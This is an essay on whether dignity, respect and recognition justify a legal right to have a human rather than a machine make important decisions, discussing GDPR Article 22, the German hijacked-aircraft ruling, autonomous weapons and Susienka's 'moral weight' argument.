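# Why a Person Should Decide: Dignity, Respect and Being Heard as Grounds for a Right to a Human Decision

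## What a right to a human decision is, and what a justification must show

A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person, not just a machine, make or review an important decision about oneself. Catherine Taylor's case shows why someone might want one. She lived in Arkansas and sought federal housing assistance, but failed an automated background check that had gathered data from the web. The check had confused her record, and the mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the story in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, retells it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He says it raises perhaps the most powerful of the worries behind the demand for such a right, but he goes on to argue that the demand is mistaken.

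Taylor received a machine decision, meaning that an automated system settled her case and no person exercised judgment between its output and the refusal. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms that a right against such decisions can take. The first is an appeal, in which the machine decides first and a person with the power to change the result then reviews it. The second is an opt-out, which would have let Taylor ask for a housing officer to decide instead of the machine. The third is a legal ban on machine decisions of this kind, whatever the applicant wants.

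How well a right to a human decision protects people depends largely on who has to act. An appeal does little for someone who does not know that a machine refused her, or who has no time to complain. Opting out is harder still, because she must see the danger before anything has gone wrong. A ban protects people who would never have asked for a human decision, but it also denies a machine decision to applicants who would have preferred one, perhaps because they expect the local official to be prejudiced.

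### The law up to late 2026

France legislated first. Celeste and De Gregorio trace the French law through its drafts in *Digital Humanism* (2022). A government bill of 1976 would have stopped courts and public authorities from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated data processing. Under the 1978 statute, courts could not base such an assessment even partly on an automated profile of someone's personality, while public bodies and private firms could use one as long as it was not the whole basis of the decision. A parliamentary committee defended the stricter rule for courts in 1977 by saying that judicial decisions should stay "certainly fallible, but essentially human". French law still has a version of that rule.

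The idea entered European law through Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to pass their own laws. Huq finds little evidence of why the drafters wanted it. He dismisses as a tautology one explanation, that automation reduces people's role in shaping decisions. But Celeste and De Gregorio find a reason in the European Commission's 1990 argument that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. That objection would apply even if a machine had perfect data.

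Today's version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018 and binds companies and public bodies directly. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In some of these cases the person keeps a lesser right of appeal, which lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Lawyers disagree about the form of the main right. Huq reads it as an opt-out, as does Shany in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), while Celeste and De Gregorio call it a prohibition. The difference would matter to someone like Taylor, who had no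 reason to opt out of a check she expected to pass.

The word "solely" also causes trouble. An official EU working party advised that Article 22 applies only where no human takes part in the decision, and that "meaningful" review by a person puts a decision outside it. Huq points out that the GDPR does not define such review. The reviewer might have to reconsider the merits of the case, or only check that the procedure ran correctly. An official who only confirmed that the background check had run would not have helped Taylor.

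Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as revised in 2018, is worded more narrowly. It protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", which emphasizes being heard. In December 2023 Shany counted 31 of the 38 ratifications the revised treaty needs to take effect. He also found versions of the right in a Chinese law of 2021, an African Union convention and the consumer laws of some American states, and he argues that it is becoming a universal human right. That may be premature, since by his own account states still differ over which decisions the right covers, how much human involvement it requires and which of the three forms it takes.

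American courts have addressed the question through criminal procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use at his sentencing of a risk score produced by a program called COMPAS. He objected that he could not properly examine how the program worked, and that it relied on data about groups rather than about him. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, partly because the program used only public data and data he had supplied himself, which he could deny or explain. But it added that a court may not treat the score as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq takes this to rule out full automation, so a judge may consider the score but must still make the decision.

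The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, a firm could treat a machine decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Member states seem to have been wary too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes that position and mentions no change to Article 22, although a summary of a long legal text could easily omit one. The European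 Parliament had yet to adopt its own position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* appeared. The existing Article 22 remains law until the two agree.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. For most decisions, the law therefore provides an appeal rather than requiring a person to decide at the outset. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

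### Which human judgment counts

To make sense, these laws must require more than human involvement at some point, because every automated decision already has that. Huq describes how people are involved. Engineers choose the kind of model. If it is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units, they decide how many layers it has and how to connect them. They select the past cases from which it learns, which record other people's actions and prejudices. They also label the data, tune the program until its results look good enough, and maintain it. Read literally, "based solely on automated processing" would describe no decision, and Article 22 would never apply.

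Huq resolves this by asking when the human judgment takes place. Whoever designed Taylor's background check exercised plenty of judgment, but before she applied and without considering her. He argues that for the right to have any content, it must either require human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person or remove the machine from the decision. He compares this to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and lawmakers fix its content in advance. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court works out what it required after somebody has driven. Someone who demands a human decision wants a person to supply the grounds for it while considering the actual case.

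This clarifies what the right is but makes it harder to defend. The designers are human too, and their choices largely determine who gets a home, so a defender of the right must explain why a later judgment should be worth more than theirs. Huq warns that without an explanation the right amounts to something like an aesthetic preference. One answer is that a person looking at the case can notice what nobody foresaw, as Taylor's official did. That is a good reason for review, but it depends on catching errors, so it would no longer support a human decision if a machine made fewer of them.

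A right to a human decision is also different from a right to an explanation, because a person can get either one without the other. Lawyers dispute whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and Huq treats it as a separate question. Taylor could have received a clear explanation that the program had attached the wrong record to her name and still have found nobody with the power to correct it. Juries are made up of people, but in American criminal trials they ordinarily convict or acquit without giving reasons.

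A right to an accurate decision is also different from a right to a human one. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions. Huq reports that these decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate. They were about where to dig, not judgments on people, so the right does not cover them, but they show that choosing human decisions can reduce accuracy. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that rests on sound data and meets standards of accuracy, due process, privacy and equality.

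### Supposing the machine is no worse

Taylor's story does not show which of these rights she needed. It is persuasive largely because the machine was wrong and a person corrected it, but a program that matched names to records more carefully might have helped her just as well, and sooner. O'Neil's praise for the official as "one conscientious human being" also suggests that having just any person decide might not have been enough, since many people accept a computer's answer without checking it.

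Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reasons for a right to a human decision. Instrumental reasons concern the results of a procedure. One might favor human review, for example, because it catches errors or exposes a fault in the program that would have harmed later applicants. Non-instrumental reasons apply whatever the results. For example, someone might think that a defendant should be able to speak before sentencing even when nothing they say will change the sentence.

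In a real dispute the two kinds occur together, and people who object to a machine may not know which one motivates them. The equal-accuracy assumption separates them by granting, for the sake of argument, that the machine errs no more often than the human would. Suppose that Taylor's background check is as reliable as the best housing officer, and that it correctly refuses an applicant. If her objection disappears, she wanted fewer mistakes, and a better machine could give her that. If she can still reasonably say that somebody should have looked at her case, she is asking for something other than accuracy, and those who defend her demand have to say what it is.

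The assumption needs some care, because two equally accurate deciders can make different mistakes. Suppose a machine and an official would each get five applications in a hundred wrong, but not the same five. An official who reviews the machine's refusals might catch some of its errors, though the official might also overturn correct decisions. Review could therefore improve accuracy even though neither is the better decider. To isolate the moral question, we have to compare whole procedures and suppose that adding a person doesn't change the number of errors. The errors must also be equally serious and fall on the same sorts of people. If a machine matched officials' overall accuracy but made most of its mistakes about the poor, there would still be an obvious complaint, but it would be about unfair errors, whoever made them.

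The assumption also leaves some instrumental reasons for a human decision. People might trust or obey a housing office more readily if they can speak to someone there, and an institution run by machines might gain too much power over those who depend on it. Both reasons concern consequences other than accuracy, so an objection that still holds under the assumption may rest on one of them rather than on anything as deep as dignity.

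Accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare a decision with. Whether a criminal record belonged to Taylor is a question of fact, but how severe a punishment someone deserves is not a question of fact in the same way. There may be no agreed answer against which to count a judge's errors or a machine's. Huq would keep machines out of such ethical judgments, and out of any decision with no measurable outcome to predict. So the assumption works best for decisions like the one about Taylor's record, and is less clear in the courtroom, where the French legislators were most anxious to keep a human.

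The assumption is meant to find out what the objection to machine decisions is, so it makes no claim about how good machines are. Huq's own view of the facts is mixed. He thinks human deciders are biased and inconsistent, and cites a study of American asylum cases in which the relevant facts of a case explained only about a third of the outcomes. Machines learn from polluted data and can reproduce old prejudices, but he thinks they can in principle predict better than people, and that the law should push for better ones. Someone who disagrees with him about all of this can still use the assumption.

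A reason that passes the test may still be too weak to support a right. Defenders of human decisions have an easy case when humans and machines are equally accurate, because the person gives up no accuracy by having a human decide. Celeste and De Gregorio raise the harder case by asking why the law should limit automated decisions that appear to be quicker and more accurate than human judgment. They reply that human beings and their dignity should outrank technology and economic efficiency. But greater accuracy also matters to the person affected. An applicant for housing, for example, goes without a home if the procedure wrongly refuses her. Defenders of the right must therefore say what a human decider gives her that is worth a greater risk of that mistake.

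## Dignity: being treated as an object or as a statistic

Defenders of the right most often argue that a human decision respects the applicant's dignity, the worth or standing that every person has equally. They may object that a machine decision treats her as a thing to be sorted and passed along, or that it judges her by what other people have done when the institution owed her a judgment on her own case.

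People often complain both that they were treated as a statistic and that no person decided their case, but a remedy for one complaint may not address the other. During the Covid-19 pandemic, students in the UK and elsewhere in Europe could not sit the exams they needed for university, and exam bodies used algorithms to predict their grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, objects that such algorithms reduce students to "mere statistics" without applying human judgment. If a teacher had worked out the same averages by hand, a person would have decided, but each student would still have been treated as a statistic. If a machine had instead marked papers the students had actually written, it would have graded them on their own work, but no person would have decided.

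### What "dignity" means

Lawyers use "dignity" in several senses, so an appeal to dignity does not identify the specific complaint. Leslie Meltzer Henry, an American law professor, found five senses in the opinions of the US Supreme Court: the status of an institution or office, equality, liberty, personal integrity, and the collective virtue of a society that behaves decently. Orwat (2024) divides the idea differently in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*. His list includes protection against being used as an instrument, protection of people's power to shape their own lives, and protection against humiliation.

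The same program can respect dignity in one of these senses and violate it in another. A program that decides welfare claims might treat claimants equally, because they all answer the same questions, yet limit their liberty, because nobody can work out how to meet its requirements. Huq also raises the possibility that such a program might spare claimants some of the humiliation of pleading with an official. Anyone who claims that the program violates dignity still has to explain what it denies people and why the state owes it to them.

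De Groot (2019), in *AI-infused decisions*, connects Europe's legal restrictions on automated decisions with the Second World War, when new administrative methods served the machinery of destruction and made decisions about people inhuman. This history may explain the distrust of automated decisions, but it gives little reason to prefer human deciders, because officials ran those systems.

Most writers turn to Immanuel Kant's theory of dignity. In his formula of humanity, from 1785, Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The word "simply" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, as long as she also respects him as someone with purposes of his own, who agreed to the journey and expects his fare. A slaveholder shows no such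 respect to the people he enslaves. Kant thought that people have this special status because they can reason, and can make rules and live by them. Ulgen concludes from this that policy on AI should recognize people as agents who reason and choose, and that the technology should not erode those capacities.

Scholars disagree widely about what else the formula forbids. Huq notes that one scholar has even used it to defend a right to take part in decisions, which is a separate ground for involving people. The formula therefore needs much interpretation before a housing office can use it, and German judges have gone furthest in turning it into a test that courts can apply.

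### The hijacked aircraft

The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court has read it as generally forbidding the state from turning a person into a "mere object". The most famous application is the court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, on a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it as a weapon.

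The court held that this law violated the dignity of the passengers and crew. The hijackers were already treating them as objects, and the state would do the same if it shot down the plane, because it would kill them as a means of saving others. The judges called it a preposterous fiction that people who board a plane consent to this. They also rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, since the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. Some had argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, but the judges thought this argument also treated them as things.

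The judges also doubted that a minister on the ground could know enough about what was happening on board. Pilots and cabin crew had told them that the information would be vague and could change within seconds. These doubts strengthened the court's conclusion, but its main objection would have applied even to a minister with perfect information, who would still have been killing innocent people for the sake of others.

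Shooting down a plane with only the hijackers on board would not have violated their dignity, because the state would have been holding them responsible for what they had chosen to do. They could also have saved themselves at any time by giving up their plan. The court struck down this part of the law too, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

The ruling is hard to use as support for a right to a human decision, because the law already provided for one. A minister would have considered the particular plane and given the order, and the passengers would still have been treated as objects. The court based its reasoning on whom the state would kill and why, so the same reasoning would apply if a computer gave the order.

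Even the phrase "as a means" does not quite fit the case, because the rescue would have worked just as well with no passengers on the plane, and their deaths would have been of no use to anyone. The wrong seems to be that the state would have acted as though the passengers' claim to protection no longer counted. If that is what it means to treat someone as an object, an institution can do it through its officials as easily as through a machine.

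The same court had applied the idea to data long before. In 1969, as Orwat recounts, it held that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as if they were items in an inventory. In 1983 it recognized a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide how their own data is disclosed and used. Its *Order of 4 April 2006*, seven weeks after the aircraft ruling, applied that right to electronic profile searches by the police. These cases come closer to machine decisions, but they limit what the state may collect and combine, whether a person or a machine does it.

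### Autonomous weapons

To derive a right to a human decision from these rulings, one must also claim that leaving a decision to a machine is itself a way of treating someone as an object. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, made that claim about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. In 2013, as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he warned the Human Rights Council that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

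Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from the question of whether they should choose them at all. For the second question, he assumes that the machine hits only people whom the laws of war allow soldiers to kill, and he says his answer would hold even if machines chose targets better than soldiers do. This is a stark form of the equal-accuracy assumption, in which the same missile kills the same lawful target and the only difference is whether a person decided to fire.

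Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to ones and zeros and makes him an object to destroy. The target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even in vain. Heyns adds that it is not enough for a killing to be lawful. A soldier must also judge that it is warranted, and soldiers sometimes decide that a lawful killing is not. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber that he could have shot down, and escorted it to safety instead. A machine set to use all the force that the law allows would have fired. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that autonomous weapons would contravene human dignity because of how they make decisions.

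The story about Stigler is the best part of this case because it shows that a human decider can provide something other than accuracy. The bomber was a lawful target, so he wasn't correcting a mistake when he spared it. But what he did was valuable mostly because it saved lives, and human discretion in war also gets people killed. Heyns himself says that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, fatigue and revenge. He also concedes that in modern war the target often has no real chance to appeal to anyone, but replies that until now there has at least been hope. That hope is worth very little to a crew in the path of a long-range missile.

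He also claims that the aircraft ruling supports him. In his view, the German law was wrong partly because the legislature decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that the state could kill a certain category of people. He compares this to programming a weapon, and to the mandatory death penalty, which prevents a judge from considering the particular offender. The comparison with the death penalty is fair, but the ruling does not support his reading. The legislature decided just as far in advance about planes that carried only hijackers, and the court found no offence to dignity there. The law also left the final order to a minister.

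A common reply to Heyns is that the victim dies in the same way whether a person or a machine fires the missile. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has argued along these lines, and warned against appealing to dignity too freely. Heyns answers that how we die affects the meaning of our lives, as the ending of a story affects the whole, and that people who know a machine may kill them have to live with that knowledge. They may well dread such a death more, but that does not show that the machine wrongs them in a way that a soldier firing the same missile would not.

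In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow tries to find a better argument, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at them as a subject. A soldier who checks whether a distant figure is a civilian acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and in that sense has a relationship with them. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody seems to have that relationship with the person it kills.

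Sparrow then raises a serious objection. Unless the weapon is a moral agent, it is more natural to call it a tool, so the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does a missile officer who fires at coordinates a thousand kilometres away, or someone who lays a landmine. One could answer that the more independently a weapon chooses its targets, the less it carries out anyone's intention. Sparrow takes this answer seriously but suspects that it requires a richer kind of autonomy than many of the planned weapons will have.

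In the end Sparrow relies on convention. He argues that what counts as treating a corpse with respect depends partly on a society's understanding of respect, but that mutilating one is still wrong. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets it as a widely shared belief that sending a machine to kill someone treats him like vermin. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but admits that it makes the case much weaker than their critics might like. In a 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* and published in the same journal, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that the difference Sparrow sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and so cannot support a moral distinction.

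An argument based on convention would also be hard to extend to ordinary decisions. Someone would have to show that people regard an automated credit check or housing decision as an insult, and hostility to killer robots is not evidence of that. The argument would no longer hold if people stopped minding machine decisions.

### Who treats whom as a means

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues more directly from Kant that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, then it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This argument is weaker than it sounds. A traffic light is a mere means and determines which drivers wait, but that doesn't mean anyone is using those drivers as mere means.

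Kant's formula applies to agents who have purposes and can act on them. A program that refuses a housing application has no purposes of its own, so it can neither use the applicant as a means nor respect her. The housing office that runs the program can do either. The complaint therefore has to be against the office, and it has to be about more than the office's decision to use a program.

Suppose an office uses a program to decide applications because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The office tells applicants what the program found and corrects a record when someone shows that it is wrong. It is hard to say which of an applicant's claims this office has ignored. Now suppose that staff at a second office approve whatever the program decides because checking takes too long. If either office treats people as objects, it is the second, where a person signs every refusal but the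 applicant's side counts for nothing.

Orwat reports a suggestion by the constitutional lawyer Wolfram Höfling. An institution's procedures will often treat the people who depend on it partly as objects, and Höfling suggests we then ask whether other mechanisms compensate for this and still secure their standing as subjects. Human review could be one such mechanism, and so could a right to see and correct the data. The objection to being treated as a thing therefore still holds, as a demand that institutions organize their decisions so that the person's own claims count. It supports human review where nothing else would achieve that.

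Someone might reply that only another human can give a person's claims their proper weight. That may be right, but it concerns recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. It needs a separate argument, because Kant's formula does not specify who must decide.

### A judgment on one's own case

An applicant might accept all this and still object to being treated as a statistic. The idea, as Huq states it, is that the state should act against a person only on the basis of her own behaviour or merits. He finds it in the GDPR, which mentions "profiling" as a form of automated processing, and in American courts. A Massachusetts court said in 1945 that "mathematical chances" could not make a defendant liable for an injury, and other courts have asked for "individualized evidence". The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that such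 evidence must have a suitable causal connection with the particular event.

Orwat explains that instead of assessing a person individually, algorithms often rely on characteristics that are easy to find out. An airline that wants to know whether someone can still fly a plane safely, for example, uses age, because age correlates with ability and examining each pilot would be expensive. A machine-learning system does the same with many more characteristics, and it often builds its categories from data about groups to which the person never belonged. Orwat points out that when engineers say they are predicting something about a person, they are assigning her to a category, with an expectation about how people in that category will turn out.

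But people made rules about age long before they had computers, and Orwat himself says that human deciders generalize too. A housing officer who turns down an applicant because she reminds him of others who stopped paying is also using a statistic, drawn from a small, unrecorded sample that she cannot inspect. Huq goes further and says that ignoring individual differences is not always wrong. A general military draft ignores them deliberately so that everyone shares the burden equally. He adds that even good judgment often depends on sound generalizations.

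On a definition that Huq draws from the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a decider treats someone as an individual by considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. Using statistics is therefore insulting only when the decider ignores other relevant information that is at hand. A background check that gave an applicant somebody else's criminal record because it ignored an available date of birth would fail this standard, as would an official who ignored the date. A program that considered it would pass, and could probably check many more such details than an official has time for.

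The definition uncomfortably implies that the more an institution knows about people, the better it can treat them as individuals, and that a state that knew everything would do it best. Yet the German court thought in 1969 that a complete catalogue of someone's personality was an offence against dignity. A person may reasonably prefer a cruder decision to having an institution hold more intimate information about them. How serious this problem is depends largely on how far "reasonably available" allows for privacy, and a human decider faces the same trade-off between privacy and individual treatment as a machine.

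Another version of the complaint concerns luck, since machines often rely on characteristics that people did not choose. Some egalitarians think society should reduce the effects of unchosen bad luck as far as it can. Huq doubts that this argument succeeds, because many accepted grounds for treating people differently are also unchosen, and it is often impossible to separate what someone chose from what she did not.

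### When evidence depends on the truth

Huq thinks a narrower version of the argument is more promising. He assumes for the moment that human deciders have individualized evidence and machines have only statistics, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. In it, Huq's laptop has a screensaver that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, a friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue. Huq has not seen it, but he also believes it is blue, because it nearly always is. Both are right, and both have good grounds for their belief.

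Now suppose the screen had been red at that moment. The friend would have seen red and would not have believed it was blue. Huq would still have believed it was blue, because his evidence, the nine-tenths figure, would have been the same. The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher describe a belief like the friend's as sensitive to the truth, because she would not have held it if the facts had been different. Huq's belief is not sensitive in this way.

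The difference also shows when they are wrong. If Huq learns later that the screen was not blue, he doesn't need to look for an explanation, because he expected to be wrong about one time in ten. If his friend was wrong, something must have interfered with what she saw, and perhaps she should have a test for colour blindness. Smith says that evidence like hers gives "normic support", meaning roughly that if the belief turns out to be false, there has to be some explanation.

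The distinction remains even under the equal-accuracy assumption, because it doesn't depend on how often each of them is right. If the friend had poor eyesight and misread one screen in ten, she would be no more accurate than Huq, but her beliefs would still normally depend on the screen.

Whether a penalty depends on what a person has done matters in law because people respond to penalties. Suppose a housing authority knows that nine in ten tenants in a block illegally sublet their flats, and it fines everyone who lives there. It will be right nine times in ten. But a tenant who keeps to the rules pays the same fine as the others, so the fine gives her no reason to keep to them. An inspector who is also wrong one time in ten does give her a reason, because his finding will usually depend on what she has done.

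Predictions are different. If the authority uses the same figure to decide which blocks to inspect first, it blames nobody and loses nothing by relying on an average. Huq points out that we accept population-wide evidence as a basis for seat-belt laws and compulsory vaccination, and asks why we should not also accept it for predictive decisions such as bail and parole.

Huq accepts that the point about sensitivity might count against some machine decisions, but he does not think it supports a general right to a human one. First, the assumption behind the point is probably false, because a designer can give a machine individualized evidence and a human decider may rely on statistics. Second, most of the decisions that governments now make by machine are predictions, not findings about what someone did. Finally, Huq argues that deterrence is the state's concern, so a person whom the state fines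 on statistical evidence has no complaint of her own if that evidence is more accurate.

That last reply overlooks a complaint that has nothing to do with the authority's interest in deterrence. The tenant obeyed the rules, and she could have done nothing to avoid the fine. The German judges reasoned similarly that the state could attack the hijackers without turning them into objects, because the hijackers had chosen what they were doing and could have turned away. An authority that fines a tenant based on an average cannot defend itself this way, since it would have fined her whatever she chose. By treating her as a statistic, it also comes close to treating her as an object.

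People can have the same complaint about credit for their work. A student who worked hard in the last months before the cancelled exams could not change the past results from which an algorithm predicted her grade. But the remedy need not be a human marker. According to Ulgen, the Norwegian data protection authority objected that the International Baccalaureate's algorithm did not process grades fairly, accurately or transparently, and asked the organization to correct the grades.

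Huq's comparison between bail and seat belts is also unconvincing. A seat-belt law imposes a small burden on everyone, whereas detention before trial takes away one person's liberty because of what other people with similar histories went on to do. If the prediction rests on her age or past arrests, she cannot improve it by behaving well now. This may be a reason to detain fewer people on predictions, or to require much stronger predictions, but it is not a reason to prefer a judge's, because the judge would also be estimating what she will do from what others like her have done.

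Even where blame is at stake, a machine can meet the demand for sensitive evidence. If the state means to punish a driver for speeding, she can insist on evidence that depends on what she herself did. A speed camera provides this, because it would have recorded a lower speed if she had slowed down, whereas a police officer who fined her because most people speed on that road would be relying on evidence about other drivers. She may also know something the camera cannot record, such as that she was driving someone to hospital, and the authority needs some way of taking that into account before it fines her.

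## Recognition: being judged by a fellow human being

A program could ask a speeding driver whether there had been an emergency, check the hospital's records and cancel the fine. Some philosophers think that in more serious cases, even a program this good would leave something out, because nobody would have recognized the person as a fellow human being. This objection holds even if the program decides correctly and ignores nothing about the person.

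### Two kinds of respect

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the idea of recognition respect in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). He noticed that people use the word "respect" for two different attitudes. One, which he calls appraisal respect, is thinking well of someone, such as a tennis player for her skill or a colleague for her honesty. People have to earn this respect, can have more or less of it, and can lose it by behaving badly.

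Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact when deciding what to do. A sailor who stays in harbour during a storm respects the sea in this sense, whatever his opinion of it. When we respect a person in this way, the fact we give weight to is that she is a person, so we owe this respect to everyone equally. A judge who sentences a murderer may have no appraisal respect for him, but she still owes him as much recognition respect as she owes anyone. A right to a human decision would have to rest on recognition respect, because an applicant who has done nothing admirable has the same claim to it as one who has.

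Darwall's definition is about how someone decides, and does not require the decider to have warm feelings or to meet the person being judged. A housing authority could therefore claim to show applicants recognition respect by choosing its program carefully, with their interests in mind, and then letting it run. Anyone who thinks this is not enough needs a further argument.

In *The Struggle for Recognition* (published in German in 1992), the German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that people need recognition from others to develop a healthy sense of self. Love and friendship give people confidence in their own needs and feelings, equal legal rights give them self-respect, and a community that values what they contribute gives them self-esteem. Withholding any of these can injure someone, and Honneth thinks such injuries lie behind many social conflicts. His theory helps explain why people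 might mind a machine's decision so much, but it does not establish who must decide. If a machine reliably upheld a woman's legal rights, she would still have the same rights as everyone else.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), offers the further argument. She accepts the equal-accuracy assumption and says that her objection would stand even if human experts agreed with everything the machine decided. Her examples include a court sentencing someone to life in prison and an insurer refusing to pay for treatment that would save a patient's life. The argument has five steps:

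1. We owe every person recognition respect, simply because she is a human moral agent.
2. Some decisions cut so deep into a person's life that respecting her requires someone to bear their moral weight.
3. To bear the weight of a decision, someone must endorse it as their own judgment about this particular person, aware of what it will mean for her life.
4. A machine cannot do this, and an official who merely reports the machine's conclusion does not do it either.
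5. So an institution that hands such a decision to a machine denies the person recognition respect, even when the decision is correct.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some cases of this kind. She names Huq and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), as advocates of such a right. She is right about Tasioulas, but Huq argues against it in the article she cites.

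By "moral weight" she means more than liability to blame. Philosophers already worry about "responsibility gaps", which arise when a machine does harm and there is nobody to fairly hold accountable. The gap that concerns Susienka exists even when nothing has gone wrong. It is also clear who should fill it, because the judge or doctor was there all along and had a duty to the defendant or patient. She describes what they owe as a kind of bearing witness, in which they confront the consequences of the decision. We might worry about a judge who felt nothing when sending someone to prison for life, even if the sentence was right.

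Susienka argues that a defendant is in a vulnerable position and needs the judge to see her as a human being of equal worth. One could object that a court run by machines would treat defendants as equals by treating them all the same way. Susienka replies that uniform treatment is not enough, since a machine could treat all defendants alike without recognizing any of them as an equal.

The argument relies on the claim that respect requires someone to bear the weight of a decision. On Susienka's account, this means both taking responsibility for the decision as one's own and feeling how grave it is. Suppose a calm judge considers everything relevant about a defendant, decides on the right sentence and sleeps soundly that night. Another judge reaches the same sentence after days of anguish. The second judge's anguish may be admirable, but it is hard to see how the first judge has wronged the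 defendant. On Darwall's definition, the first judge has shown him all the recognition respect he is due, because she gave proper weight to his standing as a person when she decided. If the defendant can demand anything here, he can demand that somebody make the judgment and take responsibility for it.

Even that demand does not seem to apply to every serious decision. Hospitals often rank patients waiting for a donated kidney by a points formula based on things like how long they have waited and how well the organ matches. Few decisions matter more to these patients, yet many of them would feel less respected if a doctor looked at each of them and chose who got the kidney.

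Susienka could answer that every patient still has a doctor, who talks to her about the result and helps her decide whether to accept the organ. But that would mean recognition can come from someone who didn't make the decision, so a housing office could also let a program decide and have a kind official explain the result. Susienka rejects that arrangement for judges, so she would need to show how allocating organs differs from sentencing. The difference may be that a sentence condemns the defendant for what he did, whereas ranking patients by formula only settles whose turn it is and implies no opinion of anyone. If so, the argument is much stronger for criminal courts than for waiting lists. A refusal of housing could resemble either case, depending on whether the office refuses because it holds something against the applicant.

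### Why she confines the argument

Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions where the decider already has some relationship to the person. A trivial decision, such as a parking ticket, has no weight for anyone to bear. When a decision does have weight, the relationship identifies who should bear it. Doctors have duties of care to their own patients, and judges owe justice and respect to the defendants in their courts. She sets aside autonomous weapons and driverless cars, partly because people often have no time to take back control from them, and partly because the duties that interest her come from existing relationships.

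These limits make the argument more believable, but they also exclude many decisions that data protection law covers. A bank has no duty of care, or at least none like a doctor's, to a stranger who applies for her first loan. Catherine Taylor was also a stranger to the officials who handled her housing application, although a public housing office arguably has duties to everyone who applies.

Susienka also includes the duties that citizens have to one another, which would cover Taylor's case and almost everything else a government decides. But the whole community would then bear responsibility for a decision, and she says elsewhere that recognition fails when responsibility is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges it. So her argument best fits close relationships, in which a particular doctor or judge has taken on a particular case.

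She thinks the public should settle the exact boundary by deliberating about which values to protect, and she expects decisions about people's liberty, health and relationships to fall within it. She accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, for example when the alternative is a long delay. She would also let people choose an AI judge, as someone might after suffering biased treatment in a country that applies its laws unfairly. On this view, a person may choose to do without recognition, much as a patient may decline to hear the details of her illness.

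### What the decider loses

Susienka's other argument is that people who hand the decision to a machine degrade their own dignity, because people keep their capacity for moral judgment by using it. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has to ask whether the law is a good one. Susienka borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's point that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Her examples are people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and jurors who acquit someone because they reject the law he broke. If machines applied the law, fewer people would face that question.

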